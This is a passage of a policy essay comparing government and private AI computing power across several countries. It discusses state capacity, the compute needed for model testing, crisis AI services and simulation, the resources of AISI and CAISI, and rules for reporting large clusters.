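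Hawkins and colleagues studied nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI accelerators. Those regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI. Most countries therefore had no AI chips from these providers on their territory, so in a dispute they would not even have a site to exert power over. The count does not show how much computing each country has, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out national supercomputers and the campuses that companies built for their own models.

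The same three questions can be asked about individual sites:

| Site | Territory | Owner or operator | Main chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | American company | American |
| Huawei's site at Horinger | China | Chinese company | Chinese |
| Huawei's site at Wuhu | China | Chinese company | Chinese and American |
| Portugal's proposed gigafactory | Portugal | Private consortium | Probably American |

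The United States is strong at all three levels, although Nvidia depends on Taiwan's TSMC to make most of its chips. China controls the territory and the companies, and is replacing American chips with its own. The change is incomplete, as the Nvidia H20s at Wuhu show. The Chinese government also has broad powers to compel companies. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, it can requisition civilian resources after ordering a mobilisation. It could use such a law to gain access to Huawei's existing machines, but not to make Nvidia send replacements.

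Portugal would have to rely mainly on its contract for computing time. If its bid succeeds, the site will be under Portuguese law, but a private consortium will run it.

The EU is trying to strengthen its members' position by keeping non-European companies from running the cloud services that handle the most sensitive tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive. These rules would not end members' dependence on American chips.

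## What the gap implies for state capacity

Political scientists define state capacity as a state's ability to do what it sets out to do, and a government that depends on other people's chips may still have that ability. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman apply this definition to the core functions of a modern state: protecting the country from external threats, keeping order, providing the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They identify three kinds of capacity behind these functions. Extractive capacity lets a state collect taxes, coercive capacity lets it defend its borders and enforce its laws, and administrative capacity covers the skilled officials, records and monitoring it needs to carry out policy.

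Computers are only one possible input to state capacity. Lindvall and Teorell's *State Capacity as Power* (2016) examines how resources and policy instruments give governments power, and Hanson and Sigman summarise those resources as money, people and information. A supercomputer can help produce information, and so add to state capacity, only if the government has staff who can run it and a right to the data or models they need.

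Hanson and Sigman also warn against confusing a decision not to use state power with an inability to use it. They cite the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who separates a state's scope (how much it takes on) from its strength (how well it does those things). The US government owns nothing like Colossus 2, but the administration has asked Congress to spend about as much on the Pentagon's AI infrastructure as Colossus 2 costs. The lack of a public site that size therefore reflects past choices more than inability, whereas in Portugal it would reflect inability. Since the size of the gap doesn't show which explanation applies, it is more useful to ask what a government can do for each task.

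### Five tasks and the computing they need

| Task | Computing needed | Are public machines enough? | What else the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, perhaps 4 to 5 × 10^27 now | No | Specialist staff and data |
| Testing a company's model | About 4 × 10^21 FLOP for one set of cyber tests | Yes | Access to the model |
| Scientific and weapons simulation | Days to months on an exascale machine | Mostly | Fast 64-bit chips |
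| AI services for a million officials in a crisis | 7,000 to 70,000 H100s | In a few countries, if other work stops | A model the government can run itself |
| Knowing what companies are building | Almost none | Yes | Legal powers and analysts |

#### Training a leading model

El Capitan would need 328 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and leading runs have probably grown since that model came out in July 2025. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year. At that rate, a leading run in December 2026 would require 3.6 to 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take El Capitan six to nine years. Even the 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that Argonne wants would need about 14 to 19 months at 40% utilisation. The trend may overstate the requirement, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a system with just over 100,000 Blackwells,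 but no public machine running today is close to that size.

However, none of the core functions on Hanson and Sigman's list requires a government to train such a model. A government would need to train its own only if it couldn't buy a suitable one or didn't trust the ones on sale.

#### Testing models before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes enough about its tests to estimate how much computing they take. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe two sets of cyber tests. One has 71 tasks in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. It gets five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other is a simulated attack on a network, scored in 32 steps, with five attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The maximum is therefore:

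(71 × 5 × 50 million) + (5 × 100 million) = 18.25 billion tokens

*GIM* (2026), a paper about a different AI test, assumes that a leading model uses about 10^11 weights for each token and does two operations with each weight. On those assumptions, the cyber tests take at most 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. An H100 running at 10% of its 16-bit peak would need about 10,000 hours. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists 5,444 H100-class GPUs for Isambard-AI, which could therefore run the tests in about two hours at the same utilisation, or 19 hours at 1%. The estimate leaves out the extra arithmetic that very long texts require, but it assumes that every attempt uses its full allowance.

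Future tests will need more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that a task that takes a person a week can take an AI agent billions of tokens. Running a hundred such tasks, with five attempts at a billion tokens each, would take 10^23 FLOP. Isambard-AI would need two days to do this at 10% utilisation and three weeks at 1%. Three weeks would take up most of the government's early access to a model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before trusted partners receive them.

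Testers who use too little computing power can underestimate what a model can do. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably do cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could do tasks that take about four hours.

For the most advanced models, however, testers depend more on the developer's cooperation than on public chips. Companies normally keep the weights and run the models on their own servers, so a government can't test them without the company's help. Public machines are more useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested one of these, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

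#### Scientific and weapons simulation

The gap is smallest for the work that laboratories bought their machines to do. El Capitan still has a slightly higher peak than Colossus 2 in 64-bit matrix arithmetic. Outsiders can't check whether El Capitan is sufficient for weapons work, because the amount of computing that work needs is secret. But the laboratory chose the design for that purpose and controls the machine.

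Civilian science could use more computing power. The one-kilometre climate model that researchers ran on LineShine simulates about one year of climate per day of computing, so a century would take more than three months. Climate scientists usually repeat a simulation with slightly different starting conditions, and ten repetitions would occupy the whole machine for almost three years. An AI campus full of GB300s would be a poor substitute. The greater danger for laboratories is that chipmakers will stop making the 64-bit chips they need.

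#### Keeping AI services running in a crisis

Suppose a government wants a million officials to keep working with an AI model after the usual supplier cuts off access. If each official uses 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, the same conversion gives 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. At 10% utilisation, this requires about 7,000 H100s, less than a third of JUPITER's capacity. If each official instead uses agents that consume a million tokens a day, they would need about 70,000 H100s, more than El Capitan could supply. Serving 100 million members of the public at 100,000 tokens each would take about 700,000 H100s, nearly as many as Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta has.

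Public machines could therefore support essential offices in the countries with the largest machines, but only if scientists gave up their time on them. The government would also need a model it could run without the company's cooperation. Open-weight models are the obvious choice, and AISI found in July that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both are Chinese, so a Western government would first want to check them for backdoors. Renting or requisitioning company chips would add capacity, but the government might have to wait for a contract or a court ruling.

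#### Knowing what is being built

Some political scientists reviewed by Hanson and Sigman treat information as the foundation of state capacity, because a state can't tax or regulate things it doesn't know about. Governments can find out how large a company's data centre is without a supercomputer, as Epoch AI's estimates show.

The American think tank IFP sees a large gap between what AI companies know and what the US government knows. Companies keep much of their knowledge secret because of competition, and policymakers get infrequent briefings that are usually too general to answer their questions. Officials need the authority to ask for the information and enough expert staff to check it, since more chips would do little to close the gap.

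### What the testing bodies have

AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. The £1.5 billion covers the UK's AI Research Resource and exascale programme, which AISI shares with other users, so it can't be used to work out how many chips AISI has for testing.

The UK government has also promised AISI dedicated computing time, which matters because demand for the public machines is high. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), published by the government's AI investment fund, Sovereign AI, reports over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if it did nothing else.

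The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money. The administration recently gave it a new name that includes "Super Intelligence", but most sources still use the old one. FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. IFP also counts part of a government loan and puts the total at about $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million.

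Gates and Szakal mention no computer for CAISI. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and sets the computing budget at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. That is about $5.7 million a year, enough for 1.4 to 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 to $4 each.

CAISI has done a good deal with these resources. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, and that the five leading American developers had agreed to give it models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the models are capable of.

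The centre's position has since weakened in ways that a new supercomputer would not fix. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more influence and money. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) shows that the halt in publishing worried a Republican senator as early as June.

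### What academic researchers can still study

Universities have fewer alternatives than governments, because they can't order a company to do anything and have much less to spend. The largest award in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a British call for research proposals, is 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, equivalent to about 160 GPUs running for a year. Four such awards would fall short of the 6 million GPU-hours that the Swiss universities used for the main training run of Apertus.

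With 160 GPUs, a research group can train small models, adapt larger open ones and study how they work internally. But it can't repeat a leading company's training run to find out which data or methods produced a particular behaviour. Some researchers get around this by collaborating with a company. AISI, for example, worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study how easily an attacker could corrupt a model by planting text in its training data. A company can choose which projects to support, though, so outsiders may find it hardest to study the questions it would rather avoid.

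Limited computing can also distort the research that universities can afford. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as published tests usually allow, and found large improvements in mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher with this many tokens. An academic team that can't afford them could therefore publish a careful result that underestimates the newest models.

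Avoiding this would cost a university a substantial amount, but far less than a training cluster. At an illustrative price of $1 to $10 per million tokens, running all of AISI's cyber tests would cost $18,000 to $180,000 per model. AISI has released a free tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, which should reduce the cost. Public money would probably help independent research more if some of it paid for large tests of company models, instead of all of it going to machines that are still too small to train a competing model.

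### Three views of the gap

#### A loss of public power

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that the federal government has been "dangerously behind on AI" for years and calls for a rapid expansion of secure government computing. The European AI Forum is similarly worried about Europe's dependence on foreign providers. On this view, power over an important technology has moved from public institutions to a few companies, partly because those companies have more computing power.

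Comparing Britain with the United States suggests that computing power is not the main source of state capacity in AI. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the March 2025 dataset of Pilz and colleagues, and Britain's share was marginal. Among public machines, America's El Capitan has about eight times as many H100-equivalents as Britain's Isambard-AI. Yet Britain's AI testing body has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to AP, and regularly publishes its findings.

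The America First Policy Institute says the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee trends such as AI's demand for energy. This explanation is more convincing than an argument about hardware alone. The view is also well supported for universities, whose researchers can't use legal powers to make up for missing chips.

#### Buying from specialists

Few people think governments are weak because they buy aircraft and electricity from companies, and supporters of specialisation would say the same about AI. This view is easier to find in government practice than in published arguments. EuroHPC plans to buy time at privately owned gigafactories, and Argonne wants private investors to finance its 100,000 GPUs. IFP partly agrees, and would assign few government staff to testing models' general abilities because industry already does this well.

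Relying on an AI company differs from relying on a fighter jet maker or an electric utility. A jet needs its maker's software and spare parts, but the maker doesn't decide which missions it flies. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to decide how the armed forces could use its model. AI companies also have no legal duty to serve customers at regulated prices, as utilities usually do. IFP reports that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, although the model could carry out serious cyberattacks.

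Specialisation also works only if the buyer can judge the product. AP compares AI with cars. The US government doesn't make cars, but its researchers crash them into walls, publish the results and set safety standards. CAISI, however, can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's responsibilities are not written into law, so a larger budget might not give it enough authority.

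#### States in command

A government can refuse a permit, delay a grid connection or block a chip export whether or not it owns a supercomputer. New Mexico, for example, twice refused a route for the gas pipeline to Oracle's Project Jupiter. The Pentagon used government power in a more extreme way when it gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a state cannot always get its way. The government could exclude the company from contracts, but it did not get the unrestricted model it had demanded. States are generally better at stopping a company from doing something than at making it do skilled work.

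Export controls can fail even to block the chips they restrict. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The allegations may prove false, but they have led members of Congress to demand investigations and stricter rules. A government has to know where chips are to control them, so its legal powers depend on the information and staff that the other two views emphasise.

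### The same chips in different countries

Isambard-AI in Britain, JUPITER in Germany and Alps in Switzerland all use Nvidia's GH200 superchips, but the three governments have different options. Germany can rely on EU law, which applies to any company that wants to sell AI models in the EU's large market. Switzerland has no comparable market, but it devoted much of Alps to one project that produced a Swiss open model. Britain, which is also outside the EU, has built up a testing body that leading companies cooperate with.

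The United States has most of the world's AI computing and legal authority over the companies that own it, but it is administratively weak because its testing body is small and depends on voluntary agreements. Congress could change this faster than another country could build a cluster like Colossus 2. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats who won both houses in November are planning investigations of AI companies.

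**China** had about 15% of the performance in the same dataset. Its government has broad powers to compel companies, and LineShine shows that it can build a leading scientific machine without GPUs. A limited supply of AI chips constrains it more, as the American chips at Huawei's Wuhu site suggest. Outsiders know too little to judge how well Chinese officials understand what the country's companies are building.

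The EU has more legal power than computing power. It can demand information from American developers even though it hosts few of their largest computing sites. But a company can respond by withholding a model from Europe, and the EU has few equivalent models of its own.

Small states usually lack both a large market and a large supercomputer, and the main cloud providers have no AI chips in most of them. They can still share the work of testing AI models. AISI agreed in May 2026 to cooperate with its Australian counterpart, and an international network of testing bodies has met in Seoul to agree on good practice. A small state could not afford half a million chips, but it could afford a dozen specialists to contribute to such a network.

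### Reporting large clusters

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained the most direct attempt to close the information gap. It required companies to tell the federal government about any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, including where it was and how much computing power it had. Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

The threshold had a technical flaw because the order didn't specify a number format. A company could reach 10^20 operations per second with 5,000 GB200 GPUs if it counted sparse 4-bit speed, but would need 40,000 if it counted dense 16-bit speed. Two companies with identical clusters could have reached different conclusions about whether they had to report.

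The main rules and voluntary arrangements cover different things:

| Measure | What the government learns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Location and computing power of large clusters | Repealed |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Cyber abilities of advanced models before release | In force, voluntary |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Abilities and risks of unreleased models | In force, voluntary |
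| EU AI Act | Which models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train | In force, mandatory |
| EU energy-efficiency rules | Power and energy use of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power | In force, mandatory |

Neither EU measure is a register of AI clusters. The AI Act covers models, which a company can train outside the EU. The energy rules cover buildings in the EU, but power is only a rough guide to computing capacity unless the type of chip is known.

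Under the American arrangements, a few officials may learn something while the public learns very little. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard under Executive Order 14409 and decides which models meet it. The federation wants independent research centres to check the assessments. These checks would add time and cost, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

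A better cluster rule would require companies to report the number and model of the chips, the IT power, the owner and the main users. Companies already have this information, so reporting it once a quarter would take little effort. It would also settle most of what satellite analysts now have to infer, such as which chips are in a hall and whether they are switched on.

Companies could reasonably object that a leaked list of their clusters could help competitors, thieves or saboteurs. A government could reduce that risk by keeping the details confidential and publishing only totals. It would also need inspectors or analysts to check the reports, because a company could hide a cluster by leaving it out or registering it under another firm's name. Satellite images and electricity records would help catch a large omission.

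For a government that already has a testing body, cluster reports would give early warning of where the next very large model might come from. But a domestic reporting rule wouldn't cover clusters being built abroad, and even a complete list of chips wouldn't show what the models trained on them can do. Ten analysts at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each would cost $3.5 million a year, less than one ten-thousandth of the price of Colossus 2.
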